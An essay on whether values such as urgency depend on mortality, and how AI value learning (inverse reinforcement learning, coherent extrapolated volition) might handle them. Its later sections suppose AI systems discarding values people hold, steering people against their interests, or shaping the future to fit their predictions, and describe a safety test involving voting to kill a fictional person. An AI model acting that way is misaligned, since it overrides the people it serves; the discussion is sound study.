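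Bernard Williams called a desire categorical if it gives a person a reason to stay alive. A woman's wish to make a violin is categorical if it gives her a reason to live until she has made one. Her wish to have a tooth filled usually isn't, because she wants that only if she is going to be alive anyway. According to *Williams on immortality*, a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, Williams concluded that death is an evil but immortality would be worse. On this view, enthusiasm for life is an artifact of mortality, because people keep it only by dying before they run out of it.

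The claim that a person's character must stay fixed is hard to accept. The bookkeeper wants very different things at 41 than she did at 15, and she does not think her 15-year-old self has died. If her character can keep changing slowly, she can keep acquiring new desires.

Even someone whose character never changed might not run out of things to enjoy. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams that many pleasures are repeatable. They need not lose their appeal if people space them out and mix them with others, as Oskam and Buben (2026) summarise his reply in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*. A woman who would hate to hear the same cello suite every morning might gladly hear it once a year. But Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, is cautious about claims that friendship or art could never wear out, because people have experienced them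 only in short lives.

Boredom also depends on memory. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, observes that a meal at a favourite restaurant can seem fresh to someone who has forgotten eating it before. Suppose a woman's character lets her love only 31 projects, each lasting ten years. With a perfect memory, she would run out after 310 years. If she forgot each project within 300 years of finishing it, she could repeat them in the same order forever, and each would seem new every time.

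Williams considered people who lose all their memories at intervals, and he objected that such a future would not serve the aims for which they now want to live. Gradual forgetting partly avoids this problem, because at every moment the woman remembers the last few centuries and can plan the next few. Ferrero notes that people already relate to their distant futures in much the same way. A girl of 15 cannot plan around the commitments she will have at 60, but she can stay healthy and finish school. Gradual forgetting would still defeat some aims, such as wanting to live for 2,000 years in order to remember a dead husband.

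Greene also argues that medicine might prevent boredom directly. Antidepressants change how patients feel about their lives, and few people think that a patient who recovers has become someone else. To rule out a similar treatment for boredom, Williams would have to hold that getting bored is essential to a person's character. That might be true of some people, but others happily take the same walk and tend the same garden every day. Thomas Nagel, who could not imagine tiring of life, wondered whether Williams was simply more easily bored.

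Williams's argument is about how long people live and has little to do with whether they can die. Elina Makropulos could die, and she was bored at 342. If she is typical, a life of 1,000 years is too long, and so is an unageing life for anyone who avoids fatal accidents for several centuries. But people living either kind of life could end it when it became unbearable, as she did, while someone who could not die would have to endure the boredom forever.

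### Nussbaum on courage and other virtues

Martha Nussbaum based a different argument on the gods of Greek myth, who cannot die. In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), she argued that many human virtues, and some kinds of love, depend on what mortals can lose and would be pointless without mortality. Removing all human limits, she argued, would bring about "the death of value as we know it". The table lists her main examples, with what might remain of each if nobody could die.

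| Value | Why it seems to need mortality | What would remain without death |
|---|---|---|
| Courage | Brave people risk death for something worthwhile | Risking pain, prison or disgrace |
| Moderation | Excess can cause illness and early death | Avoiding excess that ruins work or a marriage |
| Justice and generosity | People need food and other resources to survive | Sharing comfort, opportunities and relief from pain |
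| Love of family and friends | Parents protect children who could die, and friends may die for each other | Helping each other through pain, failure and loneliness |

The argument does not apply to someone who has stopped ageing but can still die. A firefighter with 2,000 years left who enters a burning building has more to lose than one with 40 left, and arguably needs more courage.

Nussbaum's argument is weaker than she thought, even for people who cannot die. Ferrero points out that pain, disappointment and loss of standing harm people whether or not they will ever die. An immortal journalist who exposed a dictator might face a century of torture, so publishing would take courage. Oskam and Buben argue that immortals would have more at stake in one respect, because death could not release them from a life that had become unbearable.

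Nussbaum later withdrew the argument, in a 1999 reply to critics and again in a 2013 essay. The essay describes the Greek gods as beings "who can easily do anything they want any time they want", which is a much bigger difference from human life than immortality. People who could not die but still had to struggle, fail and choose would need most of the virtues on her list, though they could not give their lives for someone else.

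### Scheffler on scarce time

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that a life without death would hardly be a human life at all. He gave three reasons. Human lives have stages, and what people count as success depends on the stage they have reached. Ideas such as loss, risk, health and safety take much of their meaning from the fact that people can die. Temporal scarcity, or having too little time for everything worth doing, forces people to decide what matters most. Scheffler concluded that it is unclear whether someone who could not die would be guided by values at all.

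He assumed that everyone either dies or is certain to live forever, so his argument does not directly address a life of 1,000 years or one that an accident could end. Parts of it still apply to such lives. A woman who stopped ageing would have a childhood but no old age, and publishing a novel at 25 would seem less remarkable if most novelists lived to 1,000.

**Life stages.** Oskam and Buben answer the claim about stages with the French philosopher Henri Bergson's distinction between time as people measure it and time as they live it. Measured time divides into separate periods, while lived time is a continuous flow in which the past runs into the present and the future stays open. Children become adults gradually, and nobody experiences the completion of her own life, because she is dead by then. Oskam and Buben conclude that a meaningful life does not need a final stage.

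Bergson may be right about how time feels, but people also plan by stages. The bookkeeper thinks 41 is late to start a new trade, and that belief influences her even if she never feels herself entering middle age. Oskam and Buben also make a better reply, that societies already differ in what they expect at each age. People who lived much longer could develop new expectations, such as a century of work followed by a century of travel.

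Some people also want their lives to form a story with a fitting end. Ferrero thinks a life does not need a single story, and that stories within it can reach a resolution while the life goes on. For those who do want an ending, a life without ageing would be worse than the present one, because they would face a constant risk of fatal accidents and could never tell when they were near the end.

**Loss and risk.** If immortals could still suffer harms that call for courage, they could also suffer loss. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who replied to Scheffler in the same book, noted that immortals could lose things permanently, such as another person's affection. An immortal who drives away her closest friend might regret it forever, rather than for a few decades as a mortal would.

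**Scarce time.** Scheffler accepted that time would still be scarce in some ways without death, but he thought death caused the most important kind of scarcity. Richard Wollheim had made a similar point in 1984. He argued that someone with endless time would no longer ask whether to do one thing or another, only which to do first, and would decide based on which one conditions favoured, so weather forecasts would become extremely important.

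Greene replies that immortals could be impatient. If an immortal discounted the future at 2% a year, the first century of her endless life would account for 86% of its value. Violin making would lose more than half its value to her if she put it off for 40 years, so she would care a great deal about what she did first.

Perfectly patient people would run into problems in an endless life, which weakens an objection Scheffler could make, that impatience is irrational and so a poor basis for values. Suppose an immortal has $100 to spend on a party and can invest it at 3% a year. Each year she can have a better party by waiting another year, so she never holds one. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. She would hold the party if she discounted the future at more than 3% a year. Some impatience might therefore be more useful in an endless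 life than in a short one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if impatience were an artifact of mortality.

Ferrero gives a stronger reply, which does not depend on impatience. On this account, choices matter because taking one opportunity can permanently close off another. A father who goes to a conference in the week his daughter learns to walk will never see her first steps, even if both live forever. Mortality alone does not create this kind of scarcity, since a man with 80 years to live and only two interests, both always available to him, never has to give anything up.

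Infinite time does not guarantee that everyone would eventually do everything, as some writers assume it does. The whole numbers go on forever without repeating, and history could too. The world might also keep producing more opportunities than any one person could take.

People can have a deadline without dying. Greene imagines someone who lives an ordinary life and then, at the point where she would have died, enters a machine that gives her endless pleasure. If what she does outside the machine matters more than what she does inside it, she has reason to do it before she enters. This is a weaker reply to Scheffler than it looks, because her active life still ends when she would have died, and that may be the part of death that creates urgency.

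Immortals could also have reason to hurry if other people were mortal. An immortal doctor, for example, would still have to treat dying patients quickly. This reason would not exist if everyone were immortal.

### What small children value

Scheffler's argument concerns people's awareness of death as well as death itself. Kolodny pointed out that small children care intensely about their parents' attention, controlling their surroundings and learning new skills, yet have little grasp of mortality, especially their own. If children value these things, then people can value things without knowing that they will die.

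Kolodny acknowledged that one could resist this by denying that small children really value things. Scheffler (2012) defines valuing quite strictly in *The Afterlife*. Someone who values a thing believes it is valuable, feels emotions about it that seem warranted to her, and treats facts about it as reasons to act. A two-year-old who screams when her mother leaves may not meet that standard, but a six-year-old who is furious that her brother broke her model ship probably does. It is hard to believe that she has to think about death before she can value the ship.

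The example suggests that much wanting and caring begins before people feel short of time. It does not prove that values would survive in a world where nobody could die, because children grow up among adults who know about death and teach them to be careful.

### Caring about what happens after death

Scheffler's better-known thesis concerns other people's survival. *The Afterlife* asks how people would react if they knew they would live to a normal age, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth 30 days after they died. In another case, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can live out a normal life, but no one will come after them.

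Scheffler conjectures that in such a world people would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher would have little reason to continue, because a cure may be decades away and would mainly help later patients. Even reading, music and good food might lose some of their appeal. Yet people already know that everyone now alive will die, and they carry on fairly cheerfully. Scheffler calls humanity's continued existence the collective afterlife, and concludes that in some respects it matters more to people than their own survival.

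If so, many values require that other people live, not that the person who holds them dies. But Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, finds a flaw in the comparison. In the infertile world, nobody new will be born and everyone alive will still die. A traveller crossing a desert with apples and oranges can survive losing the apples if she keeps the oranges, but she will die if she loses both. This does not show that the oranges matter more, since she could equally have survived on the apples.

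Hiller illustrates the point with invented numbers for how much people might value each situation. The long lives in the table last as long as people now expect humanity to.

| | New generations keep coming | No more births |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive live extremely long lives | 11,000 | Unknown |
| People now alive live normal lives | 10,000 | 100 |

Going from extremely long lives to normal ones lowers the value by 1,000 if new generations keep coming, while losing those generations lowers it by 9,900 if lives are normal. That seems to favour Scheffler. But if the missing number, the value of extremely long lives with no successors, is 10,500, people would prefer those lives to normal lives with successors. Hiller suspects many people would make that choice, but this is only a guess.

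To tell whether concern for future generations is an artifact of mortality, one would need to know how much people with extremely long lives would mind learning that no more children would be born. They might be just as dismayed as people are now. If they did not mind much, then some of the concern that people now feel comes from knowing that they will die. Hiller suggests that people may want to be part of something larger than themselves because their own lives are so limited.

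Scheffler offers a more direct test, a choice between dying sooner while humanity continues and living longer as the only human left on earth. He would choose to die sooner without hesitation, and expects many others would too. But the longer life would involve the deaths of everyone they knew and then years of complete solitude, so the choice reveals little about how much they care about people not yet born.

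Some of the distress in James's novel would disappear if people stopped ageing. According to Hiller, its characters hoard goods partly because there will be no younger people to look after them in old age. Other concerns for the future depend on death. Scheffler observes that people use wills and traditions to protect what they value after they die, and that having friends who outlive them makes the future feel less like "a gathering of strangers". A woman who expected to be singing in her choir in 300 years would have less need for successors to keep it going.

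Other reasons for caring about the future would remain. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, argues that people could hope for humanity to survive without wishing to extend their own values or be remembered. They might pity the last generation, who would watch their hopes fail and their friends die, or they might think it better for more good lives to take place. Neither reason depends on how long they themselves will live.

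Cholbi describes reasons that people could have, which does not show that people usually have them. Still, a cancer researcher who wants to spare patients pain would want to just as much if she had 2,000 years left. Some concern for the future therefore does not come from people's own deaths, although nobody has measured how much. Longer lives might increase this concern. Almost nobody now worries about extinction in 1,500 years, but someone who expected to be alive then would have a personal reason to.

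### Values that would lose their point

The table compares some values in the three kinds of long life.

| Value | 1,000 years, then death | No ageing, but accidents can kill | Death impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to die for someone | Keeps its point | Keeps its point and costs more | Loses its point |
| Wills, and the wish to be remembered after death | Keep their point | Keep their point | Lose their point |
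| Comforting the dying | Keeps its point | Keeps its point but is rarer | Loses its point |
| Feeling that life is running out | Weak until the last decades | Weak throughout | Disappears |
| Urgency about chances that will not return | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Courage in the face of pain or disgrace | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Only a small group of values, such as the willingness to die for someone else, are therefore plausible constitutive artifacts, because death is part of their content. The feeling that life is running out is better classed as belief-dependent, since it would weaken as soon as people believed they had centuries left. The case that a meaningful life requires death is weak, because most of what Nussbaum and Scheffler thought would vanish without death requires only that people can suffer, lose things permanently and miss opportunities.

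Even these values would have a use if medicine ended ageing but not other causes of death. With a yearly risk of death of 0.05%, about 4 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people would still die each year, compared with 62 million now. People would still write wills, and some would die saving others. But someone with 100 friends and relatives would go to a funeral only about once every 20 years.

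## What an AI would learn from the choices of mortals

If the bookkeeper decides against ten years of violin training, an observer can record her decision but not her reasons. She may dislike working with her hands, expect to have too few years left to use the skill, or care little about anything ten years away. An AI system acting for her would need to know which reason applies, because a longer life would remove only some of them.

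### From choices to wants

Reward inference means working out what someone wants from what they choose, and the usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system learns by trial and error to maximise its score. This works for chess, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, but a rule for scrambling an egg well is much harder to write. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that best explains people's behaviour.

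The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps. From 110 million trips, the system learned how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The method has three steps:

1. Record the situations people were in and what they chose.
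2. Assume a model of how people choose, including what they expect each option to lead to and how steeply they discount the future.
3. Search for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely under that model.

In the most common model, the value of choosing option *a* in situation *s* is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next situation)

Here r is the immediate reward and β is the discount factor, the share of its value a reward keeps when it arrives one period later. A discount rate of 5% a year gives a yearly β of about 0.95. People choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(Q/σ), where σ measures how random their choices look. If someone picks one option three times as often as another, its Q is higher by σ ln 3. Choices therefore show differences in total value, but not how each total divides between present and future.

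### Guessing the discount rate

Suppose the bookkeeper is indifferent between keeping her job and taking a course that will bring her a benefit worth 100 in ten years. An observer who assumes she discounts at 2% a year values that benefit at 82 today, and concludes that she would lose 82 to effort and boredom by taking the course. An observer who assumes 5% puts both figures at 61. Both explain her indifference perfectly, but they disagree about a course that takes the same effort and brings the same benefit after five years. The first expects her to gain 9 from it, and the second expects 17.

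Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a general version of this result. They fix the reward of one option at zero, as economists usually do. Whatever discount factors an observer then assumes, exactly one set of rewards for the other options reproduces the observed choices, so the observer can never tell from the choices alone that the assumption was wrong. Slow-growing rewards can also be mistaken for fast discounting, as with the two forests.

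Researchers often simply assume a discount factor. In reinforcement learning, according to Tannira and Bettencourt, they choose it mostly for computational convenience.

Researchers also commonly assume that people's beliefs about the future are correct, but this assumption can be badly wrong for beliefs about survival. Older adults in Malawi, for example, gave estimates that implied a yearly hazard of death of about 13%, while life tables implied about 3%. If they acted on their own estimates, an AI that relied on the life tables would mistake the extra ten percentage points for pure impatience. It would still treat them as impatient after they had learned their real chances.

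### Two people who both want 110

The same problem arises even when an observer knows exactly what the rewards are. Suppose a man with a serious heart condition and a healthy woman are each indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a year. Both therefore discount at ln 1.1, or 9.5% a year. The man's hazard rate is 5% a year and the woman's is 0.1%. Assume that both know their own risks, nothing else could stop the payment, and the money is worthless if they die first. The table shows what happens if medicine removes both hazards.

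| | Man with a 5% hazard | Woman with a 0.1% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| Payment in a year worth $100 now, before | $110 | $110 |
| Payment in a year worth $100 now, after | $104.60 | $109.90 |
| Value now of $100 due in 30 years, before | $5.70 | $5.70 |
| Value now of $100 due in 30 years, after | $25.70 | $5.90 |

Their past choices did not reveal this difference. A system that learned only from those choices would make the same prediction for both people and would be wrong about at least one of them. With a one-year delay the error is about $5, but with a 30-year delay the man values a payment more than four times as highly as the woman does.

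The result also depends on the assumption that death destroys the reward. If the man values money in his daughter's hands half as much as money in his own, his risk of death accounts for only 2.5 percentage points of his discount rate, and without that risk he would want $107.30. If he values her money as much as his own, he would want $110 with or without the risk.

An observer who knows his hazard but not how he feels about his daughter can therefore still predict an answer between $104.60 and $110. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions hold under every explanation that fits the data. They also cite field experiments in which models fitted to a control group accurately predicted a treatment group's behavior. Those treatments changed people's circumstances far less than an extra 1,960 years of life would.

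### Using learned rewards in a longer life

One reason to infer rewards instead of copying behaviour is that rewards may still apply when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant. When researchers disabled two of the ant's legs, a system trained to imitate its walk failed completely, while a system that had learned the reward behind the walk developed a new way to crawl. A much longer life is also a change of circumstances, but a harder case because it changes how people discount future rewards.

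Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that rewards learned from one person's choices can be too ambiguous to predict the choices of someone who discounts the future differently. This is true even if the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how the first person discounts.

For example, suppose a woman orders a violin that will take a year to make, and she cannot cancel the order. Perhaps she will get pleasure worth 100 when it arrives, or perhaps she gets pleasure worth 95 on the day she orders it. If she discounts at 5% a year, both explanations fit her choice. Suppose also that she discounts only because she has a 5% yearly risk of dying, and that medicine then removes this risk. Ordering a violin is now worth 100 to her on the first explanation, but still 95 on the second. If she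 could instead have a cello today that was worth 97 to her, she would order the violin on the first explanation and take the cello on the second.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a given pattern of behaviour. Leaving out the time subscripts, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the person chooses *a* in situation *s*, s′ is the situation that follows, γ is the discount factor, and ν can be any function that is zero at the end. Changing ν moves reward from one date to another, and γ sets the exchange rate. In the violin example, γ is 0.95, so 100 on delivery trades for 95 on the day of the order.

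Skalse and Abate's result covers nearly every setting in which choices affect what happens next, as long as the two ways of discounting differ over the first period. It shows that misleading rewards exist, but not that a system would settle on one or that the errors would be large. Ordinary knowledge about when people enjoy violins would rule out many of these rewards. For a 40-year-old American, removing the risk of death would change the discount rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

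If a person discounts hyperbolically, the observer must also assume how she deals with changes in her own preferences before inferring what she wants. In Skalse and Abate's example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16 a period later, and the benefits are worth 30 a period after that. The person divides a cost or benefit by 2 if it is one period away and by 3 if it is two periods away. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home. She might join and exercise as planned, join but never exercise, or foresee the problem and not join.

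*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) addresses the opposite problem. It takes the rewards as known and infers the discounting from the moments when someone switches from one action to another, since both actions must then be equally good. In one of its two tests, a simulated person who did not know the hazard rate could spend income or bank it. The person spent at first, then began to save after surviving long enough to conclude that the rate was probably low. The method inferred discounting parameters close to those used in the simulation, even with noise added to the switching times.

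Schultheis and colleagues treat the whole discount function as the chance that a reward will still be available, so their method would count impatience from any other cause as hazard too. A system that relied on it would predict that the healthy woman would become almost perfectly patient once medicine had removed her hazard, but she would still want $109.90.

### Telling hazard from impatience

Economists try to measure discounting by finding something that changes future payoffs but not present ones. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) gives the example of a programme that mainly subsidised future production instead of paying upfront for investment. The more the recipients care about the future, the more they should respond to it. Abbring and Daljord (2018) show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this kind of evidence narrows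 the discount factor to a finite set of values, but may not narrow it to one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns from several people at once, estimating one reward function for the whole group and a separate discount factor for each member. A researcher could try this with people aged 40 and 80, but the method assumes that they want the same things, which is part of what a study of mortality artifacts would need to test.

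Both approaches estimate the total discount rate. To separate hazard from pure time preference, researchers also need evidence about how people take their own deaths into account. They could start by asking people how likely they think they are to survive, and use the answers in place of life tables. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs from choices instead, but only when they already know what people want. Axel Anderson, John Rust and colleagues did this for professional tennis players, who presumably serve to win, and concluded that the players often served badly because they misjudged their chances. Inferring beliefs about survival this way is harder because it is much less obvious what people want from the next 40 years.

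Choices made for heirs would also help. Suppose the man with the heart condition would give up $100 now for $110 in a year if the money were for himself, but would accept $104.60 in a year if it were for his daughter. A 5% hazard would produce this gap, because his death would not stop her payment. But he might instead be more patient on her behalf. Researchers could avoid that problem by offering him two payments to himself, one cancelled if he dies and the other paid to his estate. If he asks for more when the payment can be cancelled, his hazard is affecting his choice. If he asks for the same amount either way, he may be ignoring his hazard, or he may not care what happens to the money after he dies.

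People whose prognosis changes offer the most direct evidence. Let *w* be the share of a reward's value that the man thinks he would lose by dying before he receives it, so that his total discount rate is *ρ* + *wh*. Before treatment, his hazard *h* is 5% and his total discount rate is 9.5%. Suppose treatment lowers *h* to 1%, he believes the news, and he now wants $107.80 in a year, which is a rate of 7.5%. His discount rate has fallen by two percentage points and his hazard by four, so *w* is one half and *ρ* is 7%.

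A real patient who recovers may also return to work, pay off debts and feel happier, and any of these could make him more willing to wait. Healthy young adults would avoid that problem, but their risk of dying is too small to study this way. A 40-year-old American who wanted $110 in a year would ask for only about 24 cents less if she had no risk of dying. Researchers would therefore need to study people who are old or ill, or ask about payments decades away.

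### Time preferences in language models

Large language models learn first from human text and then, in many cases, from ratings. People compare two answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Ratings are also choices, so they can be just as ambiguous. A rater might approve of an answer that tells a 41-year-old she is too old for a ten-year apprenticeship. The rating would not show that this advice depends on her having about 40 years left.

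However, language models do not simply reproduce human impatience. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The models discounted later rewards three to eight times less steeply than people do. The human average for *k* in the hyperbolic formula is 0.013 a day, which means a reward loses half its value after a delay of about 77 days. The models' values were below 0.005, so the same loss would take more than 200 days.

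These answers may not reflect stable preferences. Written reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked the smaller model to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, when money was useful only if it arrived before a deadline one to five years away. About half the time, the model chose the larger sum, which would arrive too late, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, so not all language models fail this way.

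*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that when models chose between a sooner payment and a larger, later one, the probability of waiting in most of the models it tested did not vary with the delay and the extra money in the regular way that discounting implies. *EconEvals* (2025) proposes scoring each model's reliability alongside its patience, to separate a consistent tendency from noise.

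*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a user asked a model how it had chosen between small sums at different dates. The model replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated where a typical person would switch, given that people discount hyperbolically. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. But if this one does, the model was copying the discount rate that people show in experiments, including any part that comes from their risk of death.

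Models also value a person's time differently depending on where the person lives. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models how much money would make up for a one-hour delay to an appointment, and changed only the user's country. The average was $12.20 for European countries and $7.50 for African ones. Across countries, average income explained more than 80% of the variation in two models' answers, while scores from surveys of human patience explained less than 30% in every model. The answers also depended on the question's wording. With one version, one model answered $25, the maximum, for all 193 countries.

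The price of an hour's delay is not a discount rate, and the effects of income and lifespan would be hard to separate in these results because people in richer countries tend to live longer. A more direct test would be to describe two bookkeepers to a model, both 41 and alike in every way except that one has 40 years left and the other 2,000, and ask whether each should spend ten years learning to make violins. If the model discouraged both because 41 is late to start a new trade, it would be applying a rule learned from short lives to someone with 2,000 years left.

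## Whether AI objectives should keep values that depend on short lives

Suppose an AI system correctly works out that a bookkeeper refuses to train as a violin maker because she has only 40 years left. Its designers would still have to decide how it should respond. The AI could respect her refusal, set it aside as a product of short lives, or ask her again if medicine gives her more time. If it advises only one person, a mistake is easy to correct. But an AI powerful enough to shape everyone's future could keep serving the values of people with 40 years left long after most people had far more.

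### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for such an AI is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004) introduced it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. In another sense, Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want Fred's volition.

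The proposal applies the same idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that these improved people shared. Each condition deals with a different problem:

- Knowing more corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's.
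- Thinking faster corrects poor reasoning, such as an elaborate plan where a simple one would do.
- Being more the person one wishes to be removes desires that one rejects. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that nobody should kill out of hatred, the AI would not count that desire.
- Growing up together brings in the influence that people have on each other, since nobody forms values alone in a padded cell.

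A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so shared wishes are not the same as majority wishes. Where the AI cannot predict what people would decide, it should leave their options open. Yudkowsky meant the scheme only as a starting point, which the AI could use to find out what humanity would like to replace it with, and he described the essay as obsolete in the essay itself.

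### How long the improved people expect to live

Yudkowsky never says how much life the improved people have ahead of them. He mentions periods of reflection, such as an extra week on a problem, a year of thought or fifty years of growing up, but a person could spend fifty years reflecting on what to do with a life of any length.

Even modelling fifty years requires an assumption about ageing. If the AI models the bookkeeper ageing normally, she will be 91 by the end and may find the idea of a ten-year apprenticeship absurd. If it assumes she does not age, she may be keen to start one.

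The assumed lifespan can reverse the AI's conclusion. Suppose a year of violin making would be worth 10% more to her than a year of bookkeeping. If she expects to live to about 80, she can exchange 40 years of bookkeeping for 30 years of violin making, which are worth only 33 years of bookkeeping to her, so she should keep her job. If she expects to live to 8,000, the training would leave her better off by the equivalent of about 785 years of bookkeeping. An AI that relied on what she would choose with the longer life, and then steered her into training when she would live only to 80, would leave her worse off by the equivalent of seven years of bookkeeping.

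The AI could avoid that mistake by asking the long-lived woman what she wants for the real woman. She would know that the real woman has 40 years left and would advise her to keep her job. But a very long life might have changed what the adviser cares about. Someone who has never had to hurry may not see why it matters to finish a novel before a parent dies.

Even people who knew more could not simply learn how long they were going to live, because a powerful AI could change that depending on what they turned out to want. The American students whom Tausen and colleagues questioned typically wanted to live only to 100, even without ageing. An AI that consulted people who expected ordinary lives might conclude that few of them wanted centuries, leave ageing alone, and so prove their expectations right. If it consulted people who expected to live 8,000 years, it might find that they would hate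 to lose those years, and end ageing. Yudkowsky recognised the general problem that the AI would help to shape the future it was trying to predict, but he had not solved it.

He lists growing old and dying among the present rules of nature and calls it the opposite of what he would choose. But he says this while speculating about what the world might become, and he thinks such guesses do not belong in the AI's first instructions.

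Designers therefore have to choose which lifespan the AI assumes, whether or not they notice. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* repeats an argument that designers cannot leave every question to the AI. They must decide whose values count, how the AI identifies them, and how it combines them. The assumed lifespan looks like another such question, because an AI that asked people which lifespan to assume would already have to assume one for them.

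Moret also points out that the standard proposal draws only on the values of humans who are alive now. Moret is concerned about animals and digital minds, which the AI would protect only as far as humans cared about them. The same is true of people born later. Most of those who would live for centuries have not been born yet, so the AI would learn how to treat them from people who grew up expecting to die at about 80.

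### An argument for removing mortality artifacts

The case for having an AI ignore mortality artifacts goes roughly as follows:

1. People hold some values only because lives have been short.
2. Lives may stop being short.
3. An AI should therefore not preserve those values.

The word "only" in the first step excludes many values. The risk of death explains less than 0.3% of people's impatience over a one-year delay, and people want children and close friends for many reasons besides mortality. An AI would take away too much if it discarded a whole value because short lives explained part of it.

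The second step is only that lives may become longer. If they don't, an AI whose objectives left out people's sense of urgency would advise them to put off things they will never have time for. Even if medicine ends ageing, the treatments may reach poor countries decades after rich ones, and they may come too late for people who are already 90. Both groups would have as much reason to hurry as they do now.

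The conclusion needs another premise, because the first two steps do not explain why a value's history should count against it, and every value has a history. Yudkowsky argues that anything a person says about what matters has a physical explanation, and that this explanation does not make the thing matter less. A woman may love her daughter partly because natural selection favoured mothers who loved their children, but learning this gives her no reason to stop.

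### Evolutionary debunking

Some philosophers add the missing premise by claiming that the process behind a value was unreliable. An evolutionary debunking argument, for example, claims that natural selection shaped a value and that natural selection does not track the truth about what is good. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains how such arguments work and what they mean for AI.

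In an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, a woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief could still be true (one species grows wild there), but she no longer has good grounds for it. Debunking a value likewise removes the support for it without showing that it is wrong.

If impatient people left more descendants in a dangerous world, natural selection would have spread the belief that happiness matters less the later it comes, whether or not that belief was true. This is a serious challenge to anyone who offers the belief as a moral principle. But it is doubtful that danger favored impatience, because in Rogers's model death rates have almost no effect on inherited impatience.

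Debunking has much less force against tastes. A man who would rather have his holiday this summer than next is not claiming that this summer matters more, so he can't be mistaken about that. He might still want to lose the taste once he knew where it came from. Dale and Saad note that debunking can matter in this way even if values depend entirely on people's attitudes, because the attitudes people would keep after reflection may depend on what they learn about evolution. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would keep the man's impatience unless he would reject it on learning its origin.

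Debunking values by explaining their origins would, if done consistently, also undermine the wish to live longer. Fear of death is at least as likely as impatience to be a product of a dangerous past, and an AI that discarded both would have little reason to help anyone live for 2,000 years. Dale and Saad suggest a safety test in which AI systems receive invented evidence that evolution led people to believe premature death is bad, for reasons unconnected with any moral truth. The systems then vote on whether to kill a fictional person in return for a slightly larger budget.

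Dale and Saad conclude that AI systems should err toward changing their values too little in response to such arguments, because a wrong response could make a safe AI dangerous, while a right one would not make a dangerous AI safe. They also warn that an AI may overgeneralize what it learns in training. An AI that learns to reject prejudice against animals as a product of tribal instincts might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family. Similarly, an AI that learned to treat haste as a relic of short lives might see an old woman's preference for her sister's company the same way and keep introducing her to strangers.

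They suggest giving power to a group of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. Humans could replace members or veto decisions. The group would often do nothing, which is safe only where delay does little harm, and delay greatly harms people who are about to die of old age.

A better reason to drop a value is that it no longer serves a purpose. The man with the heart condition had a reason to save nothing when he expected to live ten years, but not once he learned he had twenty. He changed his plan himself, so the AI had nothing to remove. The hard cases are feelings that remain after the reasons for them are gone, such as a sense of hurry in someone who knows she has centuries. Whether she should keep it depends on what it does for her now. She may be glad to lose it if it only keeps her from enjoying her time, but she may prefer to keep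 it if it gets her to finish her violins.

### Many possible long-lived selves

The question of what the bookkeeper would want after 8,000 years may have more than one answer. Her present wishes conflict and experience would change them, so her brain holds no fixed list from which an AI could read the answer. She might come to care mainly about beauty if she spent her first 300 years among musicians, or mainly about relieving pain if she spent them nursing the sick. These two versions of her could know all the same facts and still disagree, because facts alone do not determine how much beauty is worth.

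Asking each woman whether she is happy with how she turned out would not help much, because both would probably say yes, and so would a brainwashed woman.

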